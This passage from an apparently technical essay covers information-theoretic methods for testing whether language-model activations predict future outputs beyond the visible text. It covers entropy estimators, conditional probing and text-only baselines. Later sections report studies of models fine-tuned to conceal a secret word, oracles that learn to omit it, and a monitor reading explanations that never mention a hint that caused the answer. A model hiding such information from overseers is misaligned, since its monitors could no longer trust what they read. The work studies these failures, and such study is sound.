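Both gaps appear if context A is really two equally common contexts that produce the same activation. Suppose the model always writes about a fox in one and does so 80% of the time in the other, while context B still leads to a fox 30% of the time. The entropy limit is now 0.621 bits. Because the activation doesn't distinguish the two versions of A, H(Z|h) is 0.054 bits higher, at 0.675. The cautious decoder's poor calibration adds another 0.042 bits, for a total of 0.717.

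With real activations, predicting from h alone instead of the context c may in theory add no loss. Two different contexts will rarely produce exactly the same vector of several thousand numbers, and if every context has its own activation, h identifies c. A practical decoder may still be unable to use that information. Xu and colleagues use the term "usable information" for what a restricted family of decoders can extract. Restricting the family can raise the lowest achievable loss but cannot lower it.

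As sampled tokens join the context, H(Z|c) falls on average, although one unexpected token can raise it in a particular story.

### Bits gained and the share recovered

A forecaster who knows nothing about the context can do no better than the base rate, with a loss of H(Z). The gain is the improvement on this:

gain = H(Z) − loss

The most that any decoder could gain is H(Z) − H(Z|c), which is the mutual information I(Z;c). Dividing one by the other gives the share of predictable information recovered:

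share = (H(Z) − loss) / (H(Z) − H(Z|c))

This is a skill score whose ideal is the best forecast anyone could make before sampling.

Research on eye movements shows why the denominator matters. By 2014 there were over 50 models that predicted where people look in an image, and a general impression that the problem was nearly solved. In *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014) scored the models in bits per fixation, where zero is the score of a forecast that treats every point in the image as equally likely. Their baseline, which used only where people tend to look in other images (mostly near the centre), scored 0.89 bits. Their "gold standard", which predicted each person's fixations from those of other people viewing the same image, scored 2.1. The best model scored 1.29, which is 62% of the way from zero to the gold standard but only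 34% of the way from the baseline. *DeepGaze II* (2016) reported 87% on the same kind of scale.

For a language model, reruns from the same context supply the gold standard.

Neither the gain nor the share is enough alone, as these four cases show. All entropies, losses and gains are in bits.

| Outcome and decoder | H(Z) | H(Z\|c) | Loss | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in 90% or 30% of runs; cautious decoder | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.717 | 0.254 | 86% |
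| Fox in 55% or 45% of runs; perfect decoder | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 100% |
| Eight equally common animals, each fixed by its prompt; decoder narrows them to two | 3.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 67% |
| Harmful behaviour in 2% or 0% of runs; decoder always forecasts 1% | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.081 | 0 | 0% |

When the outcome is nearly random, even a decoder that achieves all of the available gain may improve by almost nothing, and an error of 0.007 bits in the estimated limit would double the available gain or reduce it to zero. When the prompt fixes the outcome, a decoder can gain two bits and still miss a third of what was available. The decoder in the last row has the lowest loss in the table even though it has learned nothing about the contexts.

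The share can also be negative. It is −125% for the overconfident decoder in the two-context example, which has a loss of 1.340 bits. It is best to average the gain and the limit over all contexts before dividing, because some contexts have almost the same odds as the base rate, which would make their individual shares meaningless.

Zur and colleagues reported KL divergences, which already have the entropy limit subtracted. Their probe's divergence was 0.11, compared with 1.53 for a uniform forecast, so the probe closed 93% of the gap between the uniform forecast and the limit. The share of predictable information it captured would be lower if the baseline were the average distribution of answers, unless all answers were equally common.

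### The limit for whole continuations

If the outcome is the entire text, the model's own probabilities give the limit without any counting. The researcher samples N continuations and averages their surprise:

H(Y|c) ≈ −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log₂ p_s(yᵢₜ | c, yᵢ,<ₜ)

Here p_s is the distribution the sampler draws from, after temperature and truncation. Suppose the model gives the next token a 60% chance of being "fox", 30% "owl" and 10% "bear". Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 discards "bear" and rescales the others to 67% and 33%, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Scoring the sampled tokens with the original probabilities would give an average of 1.070 bits. The error is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits, and an error of that size at each of 100 tokens would overstate the limit by 15 bits.

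The estimate is unbiased but can be noisy. Replacing each token's surprise with the entropy of the distribution it was sampled from reduces the noise without changing the expected value. If the decoder also assigns probabilities to whole texts, the average of log₂ p_s(y) − log₂ q(y|h) over the same samples estimates its KL divergence from the model. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) calls this average the naive Monte Carlo estimator. In a small sample, this average can be negative, even though the true divergence can't.

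The entropy of the text does not give the entropy of a grouped outcome. A story might have 150 bits of entropy, of which 0.971 concern the animal and the rest concern wording and plot. Dixon's method can give the limit for a grouped outcome when answers are short, but for stories researchers usually estimate it by counting rollouts.

### The limit for counted outcomes

The obvious way to estimate entropy is to put the observed frequencies p̂ into the entropy formula. This "plug-in" estimate is too low on average. A single rollout always gives an estimate of zero. If a context leads to one of two animals with a 60/40 split, two rollouts give the same animal 52% of the time and different animals 48% of the time. The estimate is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, so it averages 0.48 bits, while the true entropy is 0.971 bits.

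Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive the size of the error. The plug-in estimate can be rewritten as

H(p̂) = −Σ p̂(z) log p(z) − D(p̂‖p)

The frequencies are right on average, so the sum on the right, with its minus sign, has an expected value of exactly H(p). The bias is therefore −E D(p̂‖p), the average divergence of the sample from the truth. For small errors, D(p̂‖p) is close to Σ (p̂ − p)²/2p in nats. The expected value of (p̂ − p)² is p(1−p)/N, so with K possible outcomes the bias is about

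−Σ (1 − p(z))/2N = −(K−1)/2N nats, or −(K−1)/(2N ln 2) bits

The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back to the entropy estimate. With five outcomes and 20 rollouts, the correction is 0.14 bits. Sampling more contexts doesn't remove the error, because the estimate for each context is biased low and so is their average.

The correction is approximate. With two rollouts from the 60/40 context, it raises the average estimate from 0.48 to 0.84 bits, still below the true entropy of 0.971 bits. No estimator can be exactly right on average for every distribution, because the expected value of anything computed from N rollouts is a polynomial in the outcome probabilities, and entropy is not.

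The correction is too large when K is set too high. If a context always leads to a fox, the plug-in estimate of zero is correct, and a correction that sets K to five because the list has five animals would wrongly add 0.14 bits. The version in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) counts only the outcomes that appeared in the sample, which avoids this error but undercorrects when possible outcomes are missing from it.

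Unseen outcomes are a serious problem when another model sorts open-ended answers into groups by meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the plug-in estimate understates the entropy over such groups. One remedy is the Chao–Shen estimator, which first estimates coverage, the total probability of the outcomes already seen. This estimate is 1 − f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of outcomes seen exactly once and N is the number of samples. If six animals appear once each in 20 stories, the estimated chance that the next story has a new one is about 30%. The estimator scales the observed frequencies down by the coverage, then gives extra weight to outcomes that could easily have gone unseen. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines coverage with a measure of how similar the answers are, and reports benefits mainly at the smallest sample sizes.

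Bias corrections can't make up for a sample that is much too small. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied several to estimates of mutual information. When samples were plentiful, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. When samples were scarce, it averaged 3.739 bits and produced estimates as low as −3.169 bits, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative. The other corrections also failed when samples were scarce, but less obviously.

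### Corrections for divergence and squared error

A researcher might also compare the forecast directly with the rollout frequencies. The average log loss over the rollouts, −Σ p̂(z) log₂ q(z|h), is unbiased. The KL divergence D(p̂‖q) subtracts the plug-in entropy from it, and since that entropy is too low, the divergence is too high by the same amount. The corrected version is

D(p‖q) ≈ D(p̂‖q) − (K−1)/(2N ln 2)

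With five outcomes and 20 rollouts, a perfect forecast would seem to be 0.14 bits off before the correction.

The exact correction for the squared error of yes/no forecasts extends to any number of outcomes:

Σ (q(z) − p̂(z))² − (1 − Σ p̂(z)²)/(N−1)

With two outcomes, the Brier score summed over outcomes is twice the earlier formula. Its best possible expected value is 1 − Σ p(z)², the probability that two rollouts from the same context disagree. Two rollouts per context are enough to estimate the average of this limit over contexts without bias. A share computed from Brier scores is therefore a useful check on one computed from log losses when there are few rollouts.

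Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare a model with a neuron's responses to a repeated stimulus. Pospisil and Bair (2021) note in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* that variability between trials can make a perfect model look poor, and that some corrections in use substantially overstate how well models fit.

The gain in bits needs no correction for the number of rollouts per context, because it is the difference between two average log losses on the same rollouts, and the only entropy estimate it may involve, H(Z), pools all the contexts. The share does need a correction, because its denominator contains H(Z|c). Suppose there are five outcomes, H(Z) is 2 bits and H(Z|c) is 1.5 bits, so a perfect decoder gains 0.5 bits. With 20 rollouts per context, the uncorrected estimate of H(Z|c) is about 1.36 bits, and the perfect decoder's share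 appears to be 78% instead of 100%. If H(Z|c) were 1.95 bits, its share would appear to be 26%. Overcorrecting makes the share too high and can push it above 100%.

Two estimates can bracket the entropy limit, as an alternative to relying on one correction. The plug-in estimate is too low on average. Forecasting each rollout from the frequencies of the others, as Kümmerer and colleagues did with their human observers, gives a loss that is too high on average, because those frequencies are imperfect forecasts. A 60/40 context has a true entropy of 0.97 bits. With 20 rollouts, the plug-in estimate averages about 0.93 bits, and the held-out loss, with one added to each count to avoid zeros, averages about 1.00.

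### The mix of prompts

H(Z|c) is the average of the entropies within individual contexts, while H(Z) depends on the whole collection of contexts. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a story set in a forest and half for one set at sea. Half of the forest prompts lead to a fox 90% of the time and an owl 10%, and the other half reverse these odds. The sea prompts follow the same pattern with a whale and a crab. Overall, the four animals are equally common, so H(Z) is 2 bits, while H(Z|c) is 0.469 bits.

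A decoder that detects only the setting, and assigns 50% to each of that setting's two animals, has a loss of 1 bit. It gains 1 bit, which is 65% of the predictable information. On the forest prompts alone, the same decoder gains nothing, although 0.531 bits are available. With sixteen settings instead of two, each with its own pair of animals, it would gain 4 bits and recover 88%, but would still provide no information about which of the two animals the model was going to choose.

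The predictable information splits into two parts:

I(Z;c) = I(Z;topic) + I(Z;c|topic)

When the prompts are varied, I(Z;topic) is large, and a decoder that identifies the topic appears to have found much plan information. Hamill and Juras (2006) describe the same problem in weather forecasting. In *Measuring forecast skill*, they point out that people commonly pool forecasts from many places and dates as if the event were about equally frequent in all of them. When it isn't, many measures credit the forecast with skill that comes only from differences in climate. For example, a forecaster who knew which towns were rainy, but nothing about tomorrow's weather, would seem skilful.

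The remedy is to replace H(Z) with H(Z|topic), the loss of a forecaster who knows the base rate for each topic. The decoder that detects only the topic has zero gain over this baseline. A text-only reader also accounts for any other hints about the outcome in the visible text.

### Measuring shared information without a forecast

Mutual information can also be estimated without training a decoder to predict anything. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) does this by compressing activations into codes with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). The autoencoder turns each block of activations into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Its decoder is trained to rebuild the activations from that entry. Each block is then represented by a single code number.

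In their main experiment, the researchers use one VQ-VAE with 256 codes to summarise the activations from the prompt at all layers but the last, and another with 64 codes to summarise the final-layer activation from which the model draws each later token. They count how often each pair of codes occurs together and put the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. They divide the results by the largest value in the same experiment so that they run from 0 to 1.

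Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models, with the architecture of GPT-3 Small, on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sequences that follow a formal grammar, and the shared information fell quickly with distance, to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens ahead. In the other, the model received a list of connections between numbered nodes and had to write a path from a start node to a goal, and the shared information stayed high along the path. On short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which they compare to working backwards from the goal.

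They also used the path task to look for alternatives that the model did not choose. Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy that never reached the goal, with no intermediate nodes in common. For problems that the model solved, they divided the prompt code's mutual information with the unused correct path by its mutual information with a decoy. The ratio was 7.60 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.29 and 1.82. A ratio above 1 suggests that the activations distinguish correct paths from decoys even when the model writes a different path. The drop for long paths is harder to interpret because they gave each short path a single code but averaged over the separate nodes of long paths.

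#### The case against probes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer this method to probes because a probe's loss depends on how variable its target is. Their example uses a continuous range, for which the mutual information would be infinite, so the version here uses whole numbers. Let X be a whole number from 1 to 10, with each equally likely. One target is always 0, and a second equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts the first target perfectly and makes errors on the second, although only the second shares any information with X.

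This is a good reason not to compare raw losses, but subtracting the base rate solves the problem. The constant has no entropy, so the gain is zero. The other target has an entropy of 2.66 bits, and the best forecast from X has a loss of 1 bit, so the gain is 1.66 bits, which equals the mutual information. The paper also shows that one form of usable information changes when the target is measured in different units, but its example uses a numerical target and squared error. The same problem doesn't arise for log loss on a list of animals, because the list has no units.

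On the grammar task, the probes did decisively better than chance only for the next token. Without an entropy limit for the later tokens, we can't tell whether the probes failed or little about those tokens could be predicted.

#### What the estimator assumes

Counting pairs of codes requires a very large sample, because 256 and 64 codes make 16,384 possible pairs. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the upward bias of the plug-in mutual information as (r−1)(s−1)/2n nats for r and s categories and n samples. Here the bias is 1.16 bits with 10,000 samples and 0.012 bits with a million. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues print the bias with a minus sign, so their correction adds the term instead of subtracting it. This probably had little effect, since they report very large samples and essentially identical results from different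 estimators.

The codes must also keep the relevant information. By the data processing inequality, two codes cannot share more information than the activations they summarise, but they may share much less. For short paths, the VQ-VAE compressed about 591,000 numbers into one of 256 codes, and the typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations. The codes are trained to reconstruct the activations, so they could easily lose a small feature that determines the path. In tests with artificially paired activations, the codes ranked stronger and weaker relationships correctly, and larger codebooks came closer to the true values. Those tests support using the method for comparisons within an experiment, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues claim only that.

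Their normalised values also cannot be converted into a share of predictable information. A value of 0.2 means a fifth of the largest mutual information in that experiment, whether that maximum was 3 bits or 0.03 bits. Because the calculation pools all the prompts, a more varied set can raise the mutual information here too.

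## What the activation adds to the visible text

In the forest-and-sea example, a decoder that detects only the setting gains 1 bit over the base rate, but anyone who had read the prompt would gain the same bit, so it shouldn't be credited to the activation. The activation's contribution is the information it gives about the outcome beyond what the text gives. For a reader with the full context and unlimited computing power, that contribution is always zero.

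### Why the exact answer is zero

Because the context c determines the activation h, as in the argument for the entropy limit,

I(Z;h|c) = H(Z|c) − H(Z|c,h) = 0

The text determines the activations at every layer and position. Denamganaï points out that the full set of activations also determines the text, because the first layer encodes each token. The text and the full set therefore contain the same information about the outcome, while a single activation may contain less.

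In practice, activations often improve forecasts. One reason is that the reader may lack part of the context. If the model has a hidden instruction to prefer foxes, c includes it but the visible text t does not, so I(Z;h|t) can be positive.

The reader may also not know the model's weights, which the equation above treats as fixed. Suppose a lab trains one copy of a model to write about foxes and another to write about owls, then gives both the prompt "Write a story". The text leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for a reader who doesn't know which copy is running, and the activation could remove all of it. Denamganaï shows that activations can be more informative than the transcript in this case because they also carry information about the weights.

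Finally, the reader may have the whole context and still be unable to work out what the model will do with it. This is the usual situation in decoder research, and Shannon's measure doesn't capture this difficulty because it places no limit on the reader's computing power.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted version, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but only the decrypted version is of any use to an ordinary reader. Their alternative starts from a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains given an input X is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

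H_V(Z|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Z)]

Usable information is the reduction in this loss from having the input:

I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z|∅) − H_V(Z|X)

where ∅ means no input. The family must include predictors that ignore the input, so that having more of it never hurts. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose each prompt mentions a season (summer or winter) and a time (day or night). The model writes about a fox 90% of the time for summer days and winter nights, and about an owl 90% of the time for the other two combinations. A linear probe that receives the season and the time as two yes/no inputs can do no better than 50/50, a loss of 1 bit, because neither input predicts anything alone and the probe cannot represent their combination. If one of the model's layers has computed which of the two groups the prompt belongs to, a linear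 probe on that layer has a loss of 0.469 bits. The activation therefore adds 0.531 bits of usable information, although it adds no Shannon information.

A small neural network could compute the combination from the text inputs, so the activation would add nothing for that reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) finds the same dependence when comparing two representations, which may differ for a rigid reader but be identical for a more flexible one. So a claim that an activation adds 0.5 bits is incomplete unless it specifies the reader.

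Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample, but the bound can be very loose in real experiments. With forecasts clipped at 0.1% and 10,000 samples, one of its two terms is already 0.54 bits at 95% confidence, which is larger than the whole effect in the season example. Researchers usually rely on held-out loss instead.

### Comparing two readers

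For a reader who already has the text, the activation's contribution is the conditional usable information:

I_V(h→Z|t) = H_V(Z|t) − H_V(Z|t,h)

Estimating it takes two trained predictors. The text-only reader receives t, and the combined reader receives t and h. Both should have similar capacity, the same training examples and the same amount of tuning. The difference between their losses on the same held-out rollouts is the plan information over the text:

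plan information = loss(text only) − loss(text and activation)

Despite its name, this quantity does not presuppose that the model plans.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced this method for studying grammar in language models in *Conditional probing* (2021). They contrast it with the common practice of training one probe on the baseline and another on the representation alone, then subtracting their scores. That practice penalises a representation for lacking information the baseline already supplies. In the forest-and-sea example, suppose the text-only reader detects the setting, while the activation indicates only whether the model favours the first animal of each pair (fox or whale) or the second (owl or crab).

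| Input | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.000 |
| Text only | 1.000 |
| Activation only | 1.469 |
| Text and activation | 0.469 |

Subtracting the activation-only probe's loss from the text-only reader's loss gives −0.469 bits, which wrongly suggests that the activation makes forecasts worse. The conditional method gives the correct value, 0.531 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues' results for ELMo, an early language model, depended on the method they used. For parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits at the first layer above the word embeddings and 0.16 at the second, while conditioning on the embeddings gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the information apparently lost between layers was therefore already in the words themselves.

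In theory, the combined reader can never do worse than the text-only reader, since it can ignore the activation, but the activation adds thousands of inputs that it may overfit. A clearly negative estimate usually means training went wrong. One remedy is to give the combined reader the text-only reader's log-probabilities as inputs, computed on texts the text-only reader did not train on, so that it has good forecasts to fall back on.

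The activation can lower the text-only reader's loss no further than the entropy limit H(Z|c), so a small reduction may mean only that the text-only reader was already close to that limit.

Small positive estimates can arise by chance, so it helps to decide in advance what counts as a contribution. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses a tolerance of 0.01 bits to test whether one feature of a text is enough to predict its label. In a set of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text gave 0.649 bits of usable information and a list of offensive words alone gave 0.563. The difference is 0.086 bits, so the words are insufficient at the usual tolerance but would be sufficient at a tolerance of 0.1 bits. The same test can show whether the topic or length of a prompt accounts for everything a decoder appears to have found.

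### What each baseline rules out

A decoder can beat a weak baseline for uninteresting reasons. Each of the following baselines removes one of them.

| Baseline | What beating it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The outcome is common everywhere | The decoder identified the topic |
| Prompt category | The decoder identified only the topic | Other cues in the prompt |
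| Simple text features | Length or word choice was enough | Cues that require understanding the text |
| Matched text-only reader | A similar reader could forecast as well from the text | The model's processing made the text's cues easier to use |
| Another model's activations | Any capable model's processing would do as well | The target model's activations are easier to read in general |
| Shuffled activations | The extra inputs, or clues in the test itself, produced the score | Anything in the text |

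Jung and colleagues tested how well probes on the activations of four models forecast events in a story. They scored the probes by average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks the cases where an event type occurs above the others. A constant forecast gets a score equal to the frequency of the event type. The probes beat that score by 0.190 to 0.282 for the next event, and they stayed ahead of it for at least four events.

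The researchers then trained probes on text embeddings of the same story so far. The activations' advantage over the better of two such baselines fell to between 0.041 and 0.090 for the next event. Text embeddings alone therefore achieved 57% to 81% of the activations' improvement over the constant. From the second event on, no model's activations had a reliable advantage over both baselines.

Even the advantage for the next event might disappear with a better text-only predictor. The embeddings came from a general-purpose model that compresses the story so far into 3,072 numbers, which may lose details that affect the next event. Jung and colleagues say stronger text predictors remain to be tested. A language model fine-tuned on the full text would be the natural one to try.

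Text baselines also need to include all the text that the activations depend on. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene, and compared them with a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt. The probes were only slightly better than the classifier before the model reasoned in writing, but much better afterwards. The paper concludes that information about the decision arises during reasoning. That is plausible, but the later activations also depend on the written reasoning, which the classifier did not receive. Someone who read the reasoning might predict the decision as well as the probes did.

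Matching capacity is harder when the decoder is a language model. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last fifty. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it was given the same question and the full text. But the oracle had been trained to answer questions about activations, and Qwen3-8B had no comparable training on questions about text, so the training may account for part of the advantage.

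Shuffling means giving the reader an activation from a different context. If a researcher trains the combined reader on real activations and shuffles them only at test time, the loss becomes much too high. In the season example, half of the shuffled activations would be from the wrong type of combination, so the reader would make confident errors and its average loss would be 1.737 bits. Subtracting the real loss of 0.469 would overstate the activation's contribution as 1.268 bits, when it adds only 0.531. Training a new reader on shuffled activations avoids this problem, because that reader learns to ignore them and its loss returns to about 1 bit. Shuffling within each topic is even stricter, because the shuffled activations still reveal the topic.

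Shuffling can also show that the test itself contains clues to the answer. Denamganaï asked a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from a set with eight false ones, and scored the share of false accounts that ranked below the true one. Blind guessing should give 0.5, but the model scored 0.60 with evidence from the wrong conversation, so something in the wording of the accounts gave the true one away. Denamganaï therefore reports how much of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect 1.0 each kind of evidence closes. A score of 0.70 would count as 25%, compared with 40% if the gap were measured from 0.5.

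### How a decoder can forecast from topic cues

Decoders built from language models have an additional way to succeed. They can recover the prompt from the activation, at least roughly, and predict what is likely to come next from that. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. Many decoders are fine-tuned copies of the model they decode, which makes them especially good at it. A copy that has recovered the words "bedtime story" and "forest" can forecast a fox because it would continue that prompt with a fox itself. This may be enough for someone who only wants a warning. But a forecast the decoder makes this way doesn't show that the model had selected an animal, or even favored one, when the researcher took the activation.

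Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, directly tested what activations add to the visible text. Their tasks, taken from earlier work on decoders, involved facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared a decoder trained with the LatentQA method, Patchscopes, and the same language model answering from the text alone.

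| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The text-only model had no special training for the task, while Patchscopes was given many attempts at each question. If a model can do this well from the text alone, the benchmark cannot show that a decoder got any additional information from the activations.

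Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. The ordinary model's accuracy averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA decoder's. The decoder could therefore have got its score by reconstructing the prompt, though this doesn't prove that it did.

The researchers then invented people, gave them favourite foods, countries and other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. The decoder was not trained on the biographies, so it could answer correctly only by getting the facts from the activations or by guessing from the names. When the countries fitted the names, the LatentQA decoder was right 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, it was right 3% of the time, and when both names and attributes were fictional, it was never right. The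 decoder had apparently been guessing from the names.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained the decoder, but not the target model, on the invented facts. The decoder named the right favourite food for 45% of questions, with at most ten foods to choose from. The target's activations could have given the decoder the person's name, but not their favourite food, because the target had never been trained on it.

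In a forecasting study, comparing the decoder with a text-only reader that has the same knowledge would reveal this kind of guessing. Li and colleagues also suggest testing on inputs to which the target model and the decoder would respond differently. If the target tends to write about owls where the decoder would write about foxes, a forecast of "owl" is better evidence that the decoder used the activation.

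### Tests that the text cannot answer

Text inversion cannot distinguish between models given the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three fine-tuned copies of one base model, each with its own secret word. The researchers gave all three the same user message and applied a decoder trained on the original model to their activations. The decoder produced three different answers, so the difference must have come from the activations.

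A forecasting version would give several fine-tuned copies of a model the same prompt and sample stories from each. The text-only reader could then do no better than the average odds across copies, so any improvement on that would have to come from the activation. But this test would measure how well the decoder detects differences between models, which may be easier or harder than forecasting one model's behaviour on different prompts.

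Even in a test like this, the plan information estimate can be zero because the decoder fails to report information that the activation contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained twenty copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words, then trained activation oracles on the activations of these copies. On the copies with the most specialised training in giving hints, an oracle trained on the original model found the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with other words and only 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same word. Linear probes could still detect the word inside this last group of oracles. Training had apparently taught the oracles to leave out a word that was present in all their examples.

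Denamganaï found another gap between what an activation contains and what a decoder outputs. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. The transcript of the first run doesn't show this, because a model may choose the hinted answer for other reasons. A linear probe could detect whether the hint had caused the answer from either model's activations. But the explanations from natural language autoencoders never mentioned the hint, and a monitor that read them could recover little about its role.

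Researchers can also look for questions that are hard to answer from the text. To train their oracles, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but only a trained text-only reader can show that they are hard. If researchers keep the questions on which that reader did badly, they need fresh rollouts for the final test. Some of the reader's failures will be bad luck, so reusing the same rollouts would make the activation look more useful than it is.

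### One model's future from another model's activations

A second model's activations are a demanding baseline because that model has also processed the text. Zur and colleagues used this baseline to test whether Llama-3.2 3B's activations contain information about its future answers that is specific to Llama. They trained one linear probe to predict Llama's answer distribution from Llama's activations, and another to predict the same distribution from Gemma-2 2B's activations on the same text.

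| Forecast of Llama's answers | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.11 |
| Probe on Gemma's activations | 0.19 |
| Most common answer | 0.85 |
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |

The probe on Gemma's activations achieved 94% of the Llama probe's improvement over the uniform forecast. It achieved 89% of the improvement over always forecasting the most common answer, but that baseline is hard to interpret because a forecast of 100% for one answer would normally have an infinite loss. Its loss of 0.85 probably depends on some smoothing. With either baseline, a probe on a different model that processed the same text could forecast most of what the Llama probe could.

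The remaining 0.08 might be information about Llama's own dispositions. Zur and colleagues interpret it this way, with some caution, and it is the most direct evidence of its kind for sampled outcomes. But the training and test positions came from the same ten algebra questions. Since the answer distribution usually changes little between neighbouring tokens, a probe could do well by identifying the question and rough position, then outputting the distribution it had learned there. Both models' activations allow this, but not necessarily equally well, so it could account for some of the 0.08.

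The models also differ in size. Llama's activations have 3,072 numbers and Gemma's have 2,304, which gives the Llama probe a third more weights to fit. Llama, as the larger model, may also represent the reasoning better. Llama generated the text, so the text may be less typical of Gemma's training data or output.

The experiment would address most of these concerns if it held out whole questions, ideally hundreds of them, and also forecast Gemma's answers from both sets of activations. If Llama's activations are just easier to read, they should forecast Gemma's answers better too. If each model's activations are best at forecasting that model's own answers, differences in size cannot explain the result. An even better test would be the conditional version, which would measure how much Llama's activations improve the forecasts of a probe that already has Gemma's.

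*Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies the same idea to whether a model's answer is correct. It treats an activation as containing both public information, which any model could get from the question, and private information, such as whether the model managed to recall a fact. When two models succeed and fail on the same questions, public information predicts both models' results, which makes private information hard to detect. Questions that only one of the models answers correctly are more useful for detecting it.

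Studies of models' predictions about themselves, which involve no activation decoder, have produced mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on examples of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found instead that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. The results may differ because the outside model in the first study had learned from many examples of the target's behaviour, which could make up for its lack of access to the target's internal state. A text-only reader should therefore get the same opportunity, by training on the target model's own rollouts.

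### Predicting failed reasoning

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026) shows how a good text baseline can change how we interpret a strong-looking result. The researchers studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. One probe used hidden states (activations) from the steps of a written chain of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be correct, and achieved an AUROC of 0.81 for both models.

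The text baseline used eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and the number and length of its sentences. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was statistically reliable for both models, but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that it used information in the hidden states.

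Adding the probe's score to the eleven features improved the prediction, so the hidden states supplied information that those features lacked. However, the eleven features are far from equivalent to a matched text-only model. A language model fine-tuned on the full reasoning might narrow the gap further or close it.

A fixed margin can also pass one result and fail another that is practically the same. Another classifier in the study separated problems that the model could hardly ever solve from those where its reasoning went wrong partway. It beat the best baseline by 0.055 for the larger model, enough to pass, and by 0.049 for the smaller, which was not enough. The confidence intervals are more informative than these verdicts. However, researchers cannot lower a preset margin after seeing a disappointing result.

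The researchers also tried to locate the step at which the reasoning became unrecoverable. They defined it as the first step where at most 10% of new rollouts succeeded, both from that step and from every later step they tested. This step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the reasoning for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. A rule that uses only length, and always predicts the same fraction of the way through, is therefore a strong baseline.

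For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the length rule on 2,289 held-out failures in any of ten training runs. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the correct one. For the larger model, the researchers tested only one type of probe, and it did worse than the rule with all five random seeds.

These results don't prove that the hidden states lack the information. The labels came from only 4 to 16 rollouts at each tested step, so many of the labeled failing steps may be slightly wrong. For about half of the reasoning texts, the hidden state used for the final step came from an earlier step. Averaging the predictions of five probes did beat the length rule under one of two training schemes, which suggests the probes had found at least a little information beyond length.

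## Why counting tokens misleads

Someone has to define failure and label thousands of texts to find the step at which reasoning fails. Tokens need no such definitions or labels, so many studies score a decoder on tokens. Some count how often its predicted tokens match the ones the model writes. Others report how many true future tokens a model would need to see to do as well as the decoder. Both measures are easy to understand, but they can be high for a decoder that has found almost no information and low for one that has found all the information available.

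### Exact matches in Future Lens

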